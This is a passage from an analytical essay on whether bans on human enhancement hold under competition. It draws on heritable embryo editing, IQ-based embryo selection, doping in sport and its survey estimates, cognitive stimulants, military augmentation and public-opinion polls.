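Patents are another barrier. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard developed the newest editing tools, and Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that the institute's written licences forbid companies to use them on human eggs, sperm or embryos (the germline). A company needs a written licence to sell edited embryos, at least where the patents apply, but universities and government agencies do not need one for their own research.

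### He Jiankui

The best-known breach came in China. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on their embryos to disable a gene that the virus needs to enter cells. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls. The medical case was weak, because clinics could already keep a father's HIV from reaching a child by washing his sperm before fertilisation. One of the twins also seemed to have kept a working copy of the gene, so the edit might not protect her.

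Guidelines from 2003 already barred Chinese clinics from creating gene-edited children, but they carried no criminal penalty. The court instead convicted He Jiankui and two of his colleagues of illegal medical practice. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* gives He's sentence as three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, then about $430,000. The court also revealed that a third edited child had been born.

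China closed this gap in March 2021, when its criminal law set a sentence of up to seven years for anyone who implants an edited human embryo. In 2024 its science ministry issued guidelines that rule out clinical use of embryo editing. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and went back to gene-editing research. He did so without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, Foong's summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely. In January 2026, He Jiankui told The New York Times that the three children were healthy, but no independent doctor has assessed them.

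If Vinge's account of competition were right, China should have used its lead, or other countries should have hurried to catch up. Neither happened. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to produce edited babies, but no births are known to have followed. The world's ban therefore held despite a violation, much as the ban on germ weapons did. But three children with a doubtful resistance to HIV gave China no advantage over other countries, so it lost nothing by punishing the scientist responsible.

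The case also shows how poor detection is. The world learned of the twins after their birth, from journalists and He himself, not from official inspections of clinics. Someone who wanted children more than fame could have kept the births secret. Foong notes that work close to human use may be going on in secret. No further births are known, but undetected ones cannot be ruled out.

### Start-ups and a call for ten years' delay

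For several years after He's conviction, hardly anyone proposed to try again. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos for research in Oregon, told Undark that in six years he had seen no push towards clinical use until 2025, when several companies appeared at once.

- Preventive says it will study whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was considering work in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries whose bans allow exceptions.
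- Bootstrap Bio advertises intelligence openly and asks on its website why only the smart should have access to smart genes. Its co-founder has talked of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras.
- Manhattan Genomics, which He's former wife Cathy Tie co-founded, promised to prevent inherited diseases. It closed in March 2026, and Tie blamed "co-founder conflict".
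- Origin Genomics is Tie's replacement for it. Origin Genomics announced that it would work only in the United States, under an ethics board. By September 2026, according to Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, it was trying to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks.

Origin has promised to stay in the United States, so it cannot start a pregnancy unless Congress drops the rider. Manhattan Genomics had said it was lobbying to revise the rider.

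A business based on preventing disease would have very few customers. Most couples at risk can already avoid passing on a disease by having their embryos tested. Editing is the only way for a couple to have a healthy child of their own when every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen births a year to such couples in the United States. Up to 200 couples in India may be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa may be certain to pass on sickle cell disease, but few of them could afford what a Silicon Valley company would charge.

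At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, showed a slide that said germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". He said that most of the people in the room wanted smarter babies. He suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought that, with enough money, a team could probably do it within 12 to 24 months. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped to organise the meeting, wanted smarter babies partly because he thinks AI is likely to destroy the world and hopes that a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing this.

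The people who make gene therapies for existing patients want the start-ups to wait. On 27 May 2025, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and an industry body called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). ISCT (2025) argued that nobody has shown heritable editing is safe, few patients need it, and the world has not agreed on the ethics. Undark reports that the organisations expect the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade, far longer than Berry's 12 to 24 months.

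The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out, though it may influence legislatures. The organisations repeated it in November 2025 in response to the start-ups, and *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) restated the case in August 2026. The proposed moratorium is temporary, so it would not require anyone to forgo the technology for good. Two of the three reasons given for it would no longer apply if editing became safe and useful.

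### Editing embryos one letter at a time

The technique is improving. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and human embryos are bad at repairing them. When Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried it in 2020 on a gene for hereditary blindness, the repair failed in about half the embryos, and some lost the whole chromosome. Base editors nick only one strand and change a single letter of the DNA. Chinese researchers have used them on embryos since 2017, and in 2026 a team at the University of Cambridge used one to find out what the gene NANOG does in the first days of development.

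The Columbia team's June 2026 results drew a stronger reaction. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) injected a base editor into fertilised eggs that had not yet divided. They targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two neighbouring genes for the fetal form of haemoglobin. They chose these genes because other researchers had studied them well, not because any embryo needed the change. Later they took the embryos apart and read the DNA of single cells. They also used CRISPR at the same sites for comparison.

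The base editor did far less damage than CRISPR. The team found about two dozen chromosome breaks at the target sites in 23 cells from embryos treated with CRISPR, and none in 117 cells from base-edited embryos. When they injected the editor as a ready-made protein, 61% of 77 cells had both copies of PCSK9 changed, 23% had one, and 16% had neither. About a third of these embryos developed normally for several days. When the team instead injected RNA so that the embryos would make the editor themselves, all 19 stopped growing after a few divisions.

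Seven of the nine embryos the team could check were mosaics, meaning their cells did not all carry the same edit. A day after fertilisation, the egg has already copied its chromosomes, so the editor has to change four copies of the gene and often misses some. Jerabek and colleagues think editing within about 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation would avoid this.

Mosaic embryos are dangerous because clinics cannot reliably detect them. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If 16% of an embryo's cells were unedited and evenly mixed with the rest, a five-cell sample would miss them all about 42% of the time (0.84^5). The real chance of missing them is probably higher, because clinics take the sample from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta rather than the child.

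The editor also changed DNA in the wrong places, and how often depended heavily on the guide, the short piece of RNA that directs it to its target. With the haemoglobin guide, the team found unwanted edits at 11 of 14 suspected sites, and at the worst site 37% of the DNA they sequenced had changed. With the PCSK9 guide, they checked more than 120 sites and found one unwanted edit, in less than 1% of the DNA. Each new target therefore needs its own safety testing, which is manageable for one disease gene but not for hundreds at once.

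The final version, published in *Nature* in September, was less encouraging than the June draft. Despite the draft's title, the method caused large deletions, though much less often than CRISPR, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Egli said nobody could currently use the method safely to have a child, and hoped the study would discourage people from trying.

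Some of his colleagues expect the opposite. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that an informal agreement had limited embryo editing in American university laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. She called the work a gateway to enhancement. Egli disagreed because the toxicity he found would be hard to justify without a medical need. According to a column reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, some scientists privately think it is time to relax about editing embryos but are still too timid to say so in public. If Hanson is right that elites maintain these bans by agreeing with each other, these private doubts threaten the bans more than any start-up does.

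The experiments change little for intelligence so far. Egli told The New York Times (2026) that one embryo could probably take three or four edits, maybe five. At the 0.15 IQ points per favourable copy assumed earlier, changing both copies of five genes would add 1.5 points at most. A couple could expect to gain several times that by choosing among ten unedited embryos.

### Embryo selection for intelligence is already on sale

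Couples can already pay to have their IVF embryos screened for genes linked to intelligence. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, offers this along with screening for thousands of disorders and for genes linked to height. In November 2025 it ran advertisements in the city's subway telling people to "have your best baby". Its competitor Herasight also sells IQ predictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Nucleus charged about $6,000 and Herasight up to $50,000, on top of the cost of IVF. Geneticists have criticised Nucleus's predictions for traits such as IQ as inaccurate.

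American federal law does not restrict which traits parents may select embryos for. British law lets clinics test embryos only for a short list of purposes, mainly to avoid serious illness, and Germany and France are similarly strict. The Oviedo Convention limits the choice of a child's sex but has no article on selecting embryos for predicted intelligence.

National rules have not kept embryo ranking out of Britain. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that IVF patients there were using data protection law to get their embryos' genetic data from their clinics, then sending it to Herasight, which ranked the embryos. The clinic does not have to break any rule, and the parents can tell it which embryo they want.

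Companies that sell embryo selection also pay for research on editing. For three decades, Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so scientists look elsewhere for funding. The embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction helped fund the Columbia experiments, and Nucleus will support the next stage. Nucleus told The New York Times that it saw itself as a natural way to bring such technologies into clinics. The funding ban was meant to hold embryo research back, but it has also given companies that sell "genetic optimization" more say over what gets studied.

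### Whether a norm or a lack of temptation has held people back

The bans may have held because governments and scientists share a norm against altering future generations. The Oviedo Convention was 15 years old when CRISPR arrived, and its members kept its ban once editing became feasible. China tightened its law after He Jiankui's experiment. The Center for Genetics and Society infers from the survey that a global agreement may well be possible.

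The other explanation is that few people have wanted to break the bans, because editing has been unsafe and has offered very little. Greely expects that clinics won't offer editing soon because it has no good use and would make little money, although he also mentions political resistance. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) finds that all nations agreed heritable editing should not go ahead for now, but expects them to diverge if it proves safe and effective.

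Both explanations predict nearly the same record so far. Suppose the chance of no country permitting heritable editing by 2026 was 95% if a norm was holding countries back and 85% if they merely lacked the temptation. Someone who began undecided between the two explanations should then be about 53% confident in the norm. The record of the eight years since the twins were born is therefore very weak evidence by itself. Technologies that resemble editing but differ from it in one respect provide more useful evidence.

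Embryo selection carries little physical risk beyond that of IVF, and its expected gain for intelligence is larger than editing can offer. Companies sell it openly in the United States, and patients elsewhere find ways around the rules. Any existing norm seems to cover changing children's DNA but not selecting embryos for intelligence. An agreement to forgo enhancement would need to cover selection as well as editing.

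Three-person IVF is a closer match because it does change what a child inherits. A doctor puts the mother's chromosomes into another woman's egg, so the child gets its mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply energy, from that woman. Mitochondria have 37 genes of their own, which daughters pass on. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015 to prevent mitochondrial disease, and Australia followed in 2022. The American rider bars it. Clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients, according to an investigation by the news site STAT that the Center for Genetics and Society summarised in November 2026.

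Three-person IVF is evidence against a strong norm against heritable changes, since two countries allowed it once they judged it safe enough, and others have let clinics sell it without deciding whether to allow it. But it also shows that lack of benefit cannot fully explain why no clinic is known to sell edited embryos. Clinics have promoted three-person IVF well beyond mitochondrial disease without evidence for their claims, and fertility patients evidently do buy unproven treatments. Technical difficulty may explain part of the difference. He Jiankui's prison sentence, the Broad Institute's licences and the near-certainty of worldwide condemnation probably explain some of it too.

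The bans are good evidence that countries can keep a ban on a technology that few people want yet, but not that they would keep one on a technology that offered a large advantage. They also seem to have delayed the technology's arrival. The two explanations lead to different predictions if the technology improves.

| If this happens | A strong norm predicts | A lack of temptation predicts |
|---|---|---|
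| A method edits every cell of an embryo without detectable damage | Bans stay, with new reasons in place of safety | Some countries begin to license it |
| A clinic abroad announces healthy edited children | Patients' home countries punish those involved and close the route | More patients travel, and few governments act |
| Editing offers a gain of ten IQ points or more | Almost every capable country still refuses | One country allows it and rivals follow |

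A country could license editing only for couples with no other way to have a healthy child and still ban enhancement, because its people might still object strongly to it. But licensing would put trained staff and tested equipment into ordinary fertility clinics, and the ban would then depend on controlling which genes the clinics edited. The clearest test of whether such bans hold would be a safe edit with a large effect on intelligence. No one has such an edit, and Egli's limit of about five genes suggests that no one will have one soon.

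The American rider may provide earlier evidence of a norm, since Congress has to vote on it every year. If editing starts to look safer and members still renew the rider, arguing that parents should not redesign their descendants, that vote will tell us more than all the renewals so far.

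## Bans among rivals in sport, study and armed forces

People are not yet much tempted by gene editing, but athletes have been tempted by performance-enhancing drugs since the 1950s, when weightlifters began taking anabolic steroids. Athletes compete for medals that only a few of them can win. Enforcement in sport is also unusually well organised. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement founded in 1999, publishes a list of forbidden drugs and methods, and testers can visit an athlete's home without warning to ask for a urine sample.

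### Few positive tests, many admissions

Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023, and 0.80% were positive, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Athletics Illustrated notes that the 2024 report covers 3.2% more samples. The rate of positives varies a lot between countries. National Herald's *India tops global doping violations list in WADA 2024 testing report* gives India 260 positives among 7,113 samples, a rate about five times Russia's 0.7%. India's anti-doping agency says it has been testing more. More testing would explain more positives, but it would explain a higher rate only if the agency also got better at choosing whom to test. Athletes do fear the tests. At India's University Games in December 2025, only one competitor reportedly turned up for some track and field events because the others had fled the testers, according to Dawn's *WADA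 names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025).

A low positive rate could mean that few athletes dope or that the tests miss most of those who do. Tests work only while traces of the drug remain, and athletes shorten that time by taking small doses. So in 2011 the psychologist Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes about doping at the athletics World Championships in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the first event and 57.1% at the second had knowingly doped in the past year. Official tests at the same events were positive in 0.5% and 3.6% of cases, according to the review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

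An athlete who admits to doping can lose a career, so the survey had to make admissions impossible to trace. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) give the survey's wording in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*. Each athlete silently thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell on the 1st to the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born between January and June. If it fell later in the month, the athlete answered the question about doping. Only the athlete knew which question their "yes" or "no" answered.

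The researchers can still work out the total. Of 1,000 athletes, about 333 would get the birthday question, and half of them, 167, would say yes. If 457 athletes say yes altogether, the other 290 must come from the 667 who got the doping question, so about 43.5% of those athletes admitted doping. In general,

Share who doped = (share of "yes" answers − 1/6) ÷ 2/3

This works only if people follow the instructions. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) reasonably argue in *Hidden figures* that many do not. If every athlete had tapped an answer at random, half would have said yes, and the formula would give a doping rate of 50% even if nobody had doped.

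But random tapping would have to be very common to explain the result from South Korea. Petróczi and colleagues used a different questionnaire at the same two events and estimated that 21.2% of athletes in South Korea and 10.6% in Qatar had doped. If 21.2% was the true rate in South Korea, nearly four in five athletes there would have had to tap at random to produce Ulrich's estimate of 43.6%. Petróczi and colleagues estimate that 32% of those in South Korea disregarded the instructions on the second questionnaire. If the same share had tapped at random on Ulrich's, the corrected estimate would still be about 41%. Random tapping alone also cannot push an estimate above 50%, so it cannot explain the figure from Qatar. Other mistakes, such as misreading the question, might explain it.

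The questionnaire behind the lower estimates also has problems. It showed athletes four statements about birthdays, each true about half the time, and one about doping, and asked only how many of the five were true. If no one had doped, the average answer should have been 2, and each doper should have raised it. The actual averages were 1.80 and 1.95, which would imply a negative number of dopers. Petróczi and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that some athletes had deliberately picked a low number. The same correction implies that only 8.6% of the athletes in Qatar took vitamins or other supplements, while other studies of elite athletes find around 70%. Ulrich and colleagues suspect that many athletes lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads, and adjusting for that raises the doping estimates to at least 37% and 40%.

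The better argument against the high figures is that most other surveys of this kind find much less doping. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies and estimated that, in samples covering several sports, 14.1% of competitive athletes had doped in the past year. But the studies included everyone from schoolboys to international competitors, and doping is probably less common at a regional meeting than at a world championship. Blood samples from international track and field athletes in 2011 suggested that 18% were manipulating their blood, which is only one way to dope. A figure between 20% and 45% for the 2011 World Championships fits most of this evidence, but none of it shows how much elite athletes dope today.

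Even the lowest of these estimates means that most dopers get away with it. Sagoe and colleagues put the number of athletes sanctioned each year at 0.6–0.7% of those tested. If 14% dope, at most about one doper in 22 is punished in a given year, and someone who doped for ten years would have a better than 60% chance of never being caught. (This treats the risk as the same every year, and assumes that nobody is punished for an accident, which does happen.)

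Sport has kept its ban on doping even though many athletes evade it. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, says that doping can never be fully eliminated (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). But the ban can still be useful, and competition worthwhile, when some athletes cheat. Athletes who have to hide their doping take smaller doses than they otherwise might, and on most estimates the majority of competitors do not dope at all.

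### The Enhanced Games

The first Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, openly allowed doping. The organisers paid every swimmer who entered (Folsom, 2026, *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format*). *The Enhanced Games is betting big on steroids* (Murphy, 2026) reports that competitors earned "life-changing paychecks" but beat only one world record. The single record is weak evidence about what the drugs can do, because most reigning champions stayed away and dopers may have set some of the existing records.

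We can learn more from the event about how sports bodies defend a ban. In June 2025 World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, adopted a rule that lets it exclude anyone who takes part in or supports an event that embraces doping. As worded, the rule also covers people who race at the Games without taking drugs, as the American swimmer Hunter Armstrong did. The company behind the Games sued World Aquatics, USA Swimming and WADA for $800 million, arguing that they were abusing a monopoly. A federal judge in New York dismissed the suit in November 2025.

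That harsh penalty did not deter everyone. In *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games* (Stewart, 2026), Armstrong says that eight members of the national team, including world champions and Olympic gold medallists, asked him how to enter the next Games. The organisers are now offering $10 million to anyone who beats Usain Bolt's 100-metre record in 2027, though *Why the Enhanced Games offer of $US10 million* (On Line Opinion, 2026) calls that unlikely. The swimmers who asked may still decide not to enter, since a swimmer with an Olympics ahead gives up a lot by going, while one about to retire gives up very little. Federations can maintain their bans as long as an official career is worth more to most athletes than the alternative, but a rich enough investor could change that.

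The federations' power also depends on governments more than it may seem to. National anti-doping agencies do much of the testing, and an agency has a conflict of interest when its own country hosts a championship. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) reports that in June 2026 WADA announced measures to have independent bodies choose whom to test at major events, as they already do at the Olympics. The United States has stopped paying its dues to WADA. It objected to WADA's decision to clear 23 Chinese swimmers who had tested positive for a heart drug in 2021. WADA had accepted that contaminated food was to blame. By November 2026 the unpaid American dues came to $11.4 million, about a fifth of WADA's yearly budget of $56.3 million.

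### Pills for exams and night shifts

Some athletes also take drugs to improve concentration, memory or other mental performance. In a survey of about 3,000 recreational triathletes in Germany, 15.1% had used illicit or prescription substances for this purpose in the past year, and 13.0% had doped physically, according to *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models*. WADA forbids stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil during competition, so the ban on doping, which applies even to chess, already covers some forms of cognitive enhancement.

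In July 2015 a professional video gamer, Kory Friesen, said that he and his teammates had all been on Adderall at a tournament with $250,000 in prizes. Within weeks the organiser, ESL, introduced a similar ban and began testing players' saliva. American baseball had more trouble with its ban. Its major leagues began testing for amphetamines in 2006 and let players with a diagnosis of ADHD apply for an exemption. Exemptions rose from 28 that year to 103 the next. Some of those players surely had ADHD and had not needed an exemption before, but it is hard to believe that all of them did. When a ban has a medical exception, some of the people who want the drug seek it through a doctor instead.

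Students face no comparable system. A 2001 survey of students at 119 American colleges found that 4.1% had taken a prescription stimulant without a prescription in the past year. The rate ranged from zero to 25% at individual colleges, and was higher where admission was more competitive. Later national surveys found that non-medical amphetamine use among American college students rose from about 6% in 2008 to 11% in 2012, then fell to about 8% by 2019.

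Comparisons between countries are less reliable. In the Global Drug Survey, an online questionnaire, 5% of respondents without ADHD across 15 countries said in 2015 that they had used stimulants to improve mental performance, and 14% said so in 2017. The share rose from 20% to nearly 30% in the United States, from 5% to 23% in Britain and from 3% to 16% in France. The respondents were volunteers with an interest in drugs, so these figures greatly overstate use in the general population, and a change in who volunteered could account for some of the rise.

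How researchers ask about drug use matters here as much as it does in sport. In a survey of about 1,100 German surgeons, 8.9% said when asked directly that they had at some point taken prescription or illicit drugs to improve their thinking. With randomised questions, the estimate was 19.9%.

In 2011, after students campaigned for the change, Duke University began treating the unauthorised use of prescription drugs to improve academic performance as cheating. There is no widely reported case of Duke punishing a student under the rule, and it probably could not catch one without urine tests at exams. Few universities have even adopted such a rule. Universities suffer no visible loss when their graduates have taken Adderall, so they have less reason to enforce a ban than sports federations, which lose viewers and sponsors when their champions turn out to be doped.

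Only a minority of students used stimulants, even at the colleges where use was most common, and in the United States use fell after 2012 although universities had hardly tried to stop it. A simple arms race without enforcement would have led nearly every ambitious student to take them. The drugs' small benefits probably explain most of the difference. Whatever the reason, students have been able to compete with rivals who take stimulants without feeling obliged to do the same.

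### What armies use and what they only plan

Armies have used stimulants on a far larger scale than any university. German forces received some 35 million methamphetamine tablets between April and July 1940, as Germany invaded France. British and American troops took amphetamine later in the war. The United States Air Force continued to give dextroamphetamine to pilots on long missions, and the British Ministry of Defence had bought more than 24,000 modafinil tablets by 2004. These drugs help a pilot on a second night without sleep more than they help the rested volunteers in most laboratory trials. In 2002 an American pilot who had taken dextroamphetamine bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four. The Air Force held him responsible, although his lawyers blamed the drug.

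No treaty forbids any of this. Armies set their own limits, which are fairly loose. The clearest come from France, where the defence ministry's ethics committee published an opinion on the "augmented soldier" in 2020. The committee rejected genetic and eugenic practices, as well as enhancements that would take away a soldier's control over the use of force, damage their free will or make it hard to return to civilian life. It also said that France must not hold back research, in case its forces fall behind. The defence minister, Florence Parly, summed up the policy as yes to Iron Man's armour and no to Spider-Man's genetic mutation, and added that other countries might not share these scruples.

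*Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021), a joint study by the British and German defence ministries' planning staffs, goes further. It proposes that armed forces think of the person as a platform, like a ship or an aircraft, and equip people accordingly. It predicts that exoskeletons and wearable sensors will be useful soon, but that genetic engineering and brain implants will need much more research first. It also argues that national interest may settle the ethical question, because countries that decline to augment their people could lose influence and security to those that do. Vinge makes the same argument about competition. But the study is a foresight exercise and does not commit either country to anything.

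The most ambitious American project so far has been the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, chose six teams to build a device that able-bodied soldiers could wear without surgery. It had to read from the brain and write to it at 16 separate points in a block of tissue smaller than a pea, within 50 milliseconds. Some teams worked with light, ultrasound or magnetic fields from outside the head. Others wanted to put tiny particles into the brain without an operation, or to use a virus to alter neurons so that they would respond to a signal. DARPA suggested that users might control swarms of drones. The plan ran for four years, and no soldier is publicly known to be using such a device in the field.

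Other governments' claims about China are much more dramatic than what they have documented. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had tested people in its armed forces in the hope of producing soldiers with biologically enhanced abilities, but he published no evidence. A year later the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, citing work on "purported brain-control weaponry" but giving no details.

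There is less public evidence from China itself. In 2011 state media presented a pill that could supposedly keep a soldier awake for 72 hours. Military scientists in Beijing have put a gene from the tardigrade, a microscopic animal that survives extreme radiation, into human stem cells in a dish and reported that it protected the cells from X-rays. The science ministry's 2024 ethics guidelines allow research on brain–computer interfaces for healthy people only under strict conditions. In 2025 seven government bodies published a plan for technical breakthroughs in such interfaces by 2027 and a globally competitive industry by 2030. The plan is civilian, but the government has a policy of using civilian technology for military purposes.

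Armies have fielded stimulants, but there is no public evidence that any has fielded a brain implant, a gene-edited soldier or a two-way brain interface. As with gene editing, this restraint may come more from a lack of temptation than from ethics. Fear of the other side could still start a race, because planners in London could cite Ratcliffe's article as a reason for more research, and planners in Beijing could cite the British study.

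### Who does the enforcing

A sports federation decides who may compete, and it can suspend a runner for four years, cancel a result and give the medal to someone else. It is not a competitor itself, and it usually gains more from a clean reputation than from any one champion. Enforcement breaks down when the enforcer has a favourite. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the Russian hosts swapped their own athletes' dirty urine samples for clean ones at night, through a hole in the laboratory wall.

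A ban on military enhancement would have no impartial enforcer. An army has more power over its soldiers than WADA has over athletes, and most armies already test their troops for recreational drugs. But the commanders who would have to enforce the ban also want stronger soldiers. No body governs states as a federation governs a sport, so a country whose pilots took modafinil cannot be disqualified from a war or stripped of its victory.

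States can sometimes punish each other by other means, such as the sanctions in the two-state game. When everyone knows about a penalty but few cheats suffer it, we can expect roughly what happens in sport, where most competitors follow the rules and a large minority does not. That level of compliance might be good enough for an ordinary drug.

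## Surveys of what people would accept and do

Penalties can restrain a minority of cheats, but a democratic government cannot enforce a ban for long if most people want what it forbids. A lasting ban on enhancement would need people to object to the technology and to keep abstaining after seeing others start to use it. Surveys can measure the objection fairly well, but it is harder to find out whether people would keep abstaining, because few have yet seen anyone gain much from enhancement.

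### What Americans object to

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 10,260 American adults in November 2021 and asked a randomly chosen group of them about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. In *AI and Human Enhancement*, Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022) report that 56% thought widespread use of such chips would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea and the rest were unsure, while 20% said they would want a chip themselves.

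People object mostly to what the implants would be used for. In the same survey, 77% favoured brain implants that help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured them for treating mental decline in old age, but only 25% wanted people to be able to search the internet by thought. The public seems to have little trouble distinguishing therapy from enhancement, although philosophers struggle to define the line between them.

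People can disapprove of brain chips without supporting a ban, though. When Pew asked which worried people more, 50% said that the government would regulate the chips too little and 47% said too much. Most Democrats worried about too little regulation and most Republicans about too much. Some of the opposition might also fade as the chips improved, since 59% said they would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off, and 53% if they did not require surgery.

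Only 20% wanted a chip, but 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get one if chips became widespread. The pattern was similar for editing a baby's genes to greatly reduce the risk of serious disease. While 48% would want this for their own baby, 73% expected most parents to feel pressure to do it. Only 30% called it a good idea for society, so at least 18% wanted it for their own baby without calling it a good idea for society. These people might vote for a ban and then try to get around it.

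People's answers depend a lot on how pollsters word the question. STAT and Harvard (2016) found that only 26% of Americans thought it should be legal to change unborn babies' genes to reduce their risk of serious disease, while 65% thought it should be illegal. Two years later, according to Lab Manager's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies*, Pew found that 60% considered much the same thing an appropriate use of medical technology. Both surveys came before He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, so the scandal cannot explain the gap.

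Fewer people accept editing for intelligence. In 2018 only 19% of Americans told Pew it would be appropriate. *America* (1986), a survey by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found 44% approval, and the March of Dimes' *America* (1992) found 42%. The question in both older surveys was whether people approved of scientists changing human cells to improve the intelligence children would inherit. Pew offered the answer that this takes technology too far, which may have led more people to object, so the fall may not be real. But there is no sign in these figures that Americans have been getting used to the idea.

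### India and the other nineteen

Between October 2019 and March 2020, Pew asked representative samples of adults in 20 countries and territories whether changing a baby's genes for various purposes was appropriate or "misusing technology". *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2020) reports that a median of 14% thought it appropriate to make a baby more intelligent. The table shows some of the results.

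| | Appropriate to make a baby more intelligent | Appropriate to treat a serious disease present at birth |
|---|---|---|
| India | 64% | 74% |
| Malaysia | 44% | 63% |
| Taiwan | 31% | 78% |
| Singapore | 29% | 68% |
| Brazil | 27% | 73% |
| United States | 17% | 66% |
| Britain | 12% | 75% |
| Germany | 9% | 70% |
| Japan | 8% | 57% |
| Median of all 20 | 14% | 70% |

The median overstates how widespread opposition is, because it gives Singapore as much weight as India. India has about half the people in the 20 places surveyed, and weighting the results by population raises the 14% to around 40%. Pew did not survey China, where scientists have the laboratories to edit embryos and have already done so.

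Indians also distinguished much less between treatment and enhancement. The gap in approval between the two purposes was 61 percentage points in Germany and only 10 in India. Some Indians may have had no settled view, since a fifth gave no answer when Pew asked about gene-editing research in general. Still, a government that wanted to license editing for intelligence would probably meet less resistance in India than in Germany. India's medical research guidelines currently rule out heritable editing, so public opinion has not decided the law there. A worldwide ban needs every country capable of such editing to comply, and patients can travel to one that does not.

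Religion could not sustain such a ban everywhere. Among Americans with high religious commitment, 81% told Pew that widespread brain chips would be meddling with nature, compared with 50% of those with low commitment. White evangelical Protestants mostly agreed, while 61% of atheists thought chips were no different from other attempts at self-improvement. But in India, 57% of Hindus and 59% of Muslims thought gene-editing research was appropriate, so neither religion seems to produce the reluctance found among many Western Christians.

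Opposition also seems unlikely to fade as older generations die. Younger adults were more favourable to gene-editing research in most of the 20 places, but Funk and colleagues found few sizeable age differences in views on editing for intelligence. Rainie and colleagues found that the youngest and oldest Americans were about equally likely to want a brain chip, after adjusting for religion, education and other factors.

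### An experiment on following others

Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would be more willing to enhance their children if they thought others were doing it. In January 2022 they surveyed 6,823 Americans, weighting the sample to represent the country. They randomly assigned each participant to questions about embryo selection, gene editing, or a preparation course for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The course served as a comparison because parents already use it for the same purpose without genetic intervention.

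Meyer and colleagues asked participants how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to use the service to improve their child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges. They told participants that about 3% of final-year high-school students go on to such a college and that the service would raise their child's chance to 5%. They asked everyone to assume that the service was free, and asked the two genetic groups to assume also that it was safe and that they were already having IVF. They told half of each group that 1 in 10 people in the same position used the service, and the other half that 9 in 10 did.

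| | No moral objection | Average stated likelihood of use | More than 50% likely to use it | Increase in average when 9 in 10 others used it instead of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% | 4 points |
| Embryo selection | 58% | 43% | 38% | 5 points |
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% | 4 points |

The last column bears on whether abstention would be stable. If every defector persuaded at least one more person to defect, a single breach could eventually bring down the whole ban. The experiment found a much weaker effect. An extra 80 users in every 100 people raised the average stated likelihood of using embryo selection by 5 points, or one point for every 16 users. If people acted exactly in line with their stated likelihoods, and a scandal-free launch brought in 16 extra couples in every 100, one more couple would follow them. That couple's example would add only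 a sixteenth of another, so the total would level off at about 17.

So imitation alone would not undo a ban. A greater threat is that people were about 40% likely to use embryo selection even when only 1 in 10 others did.

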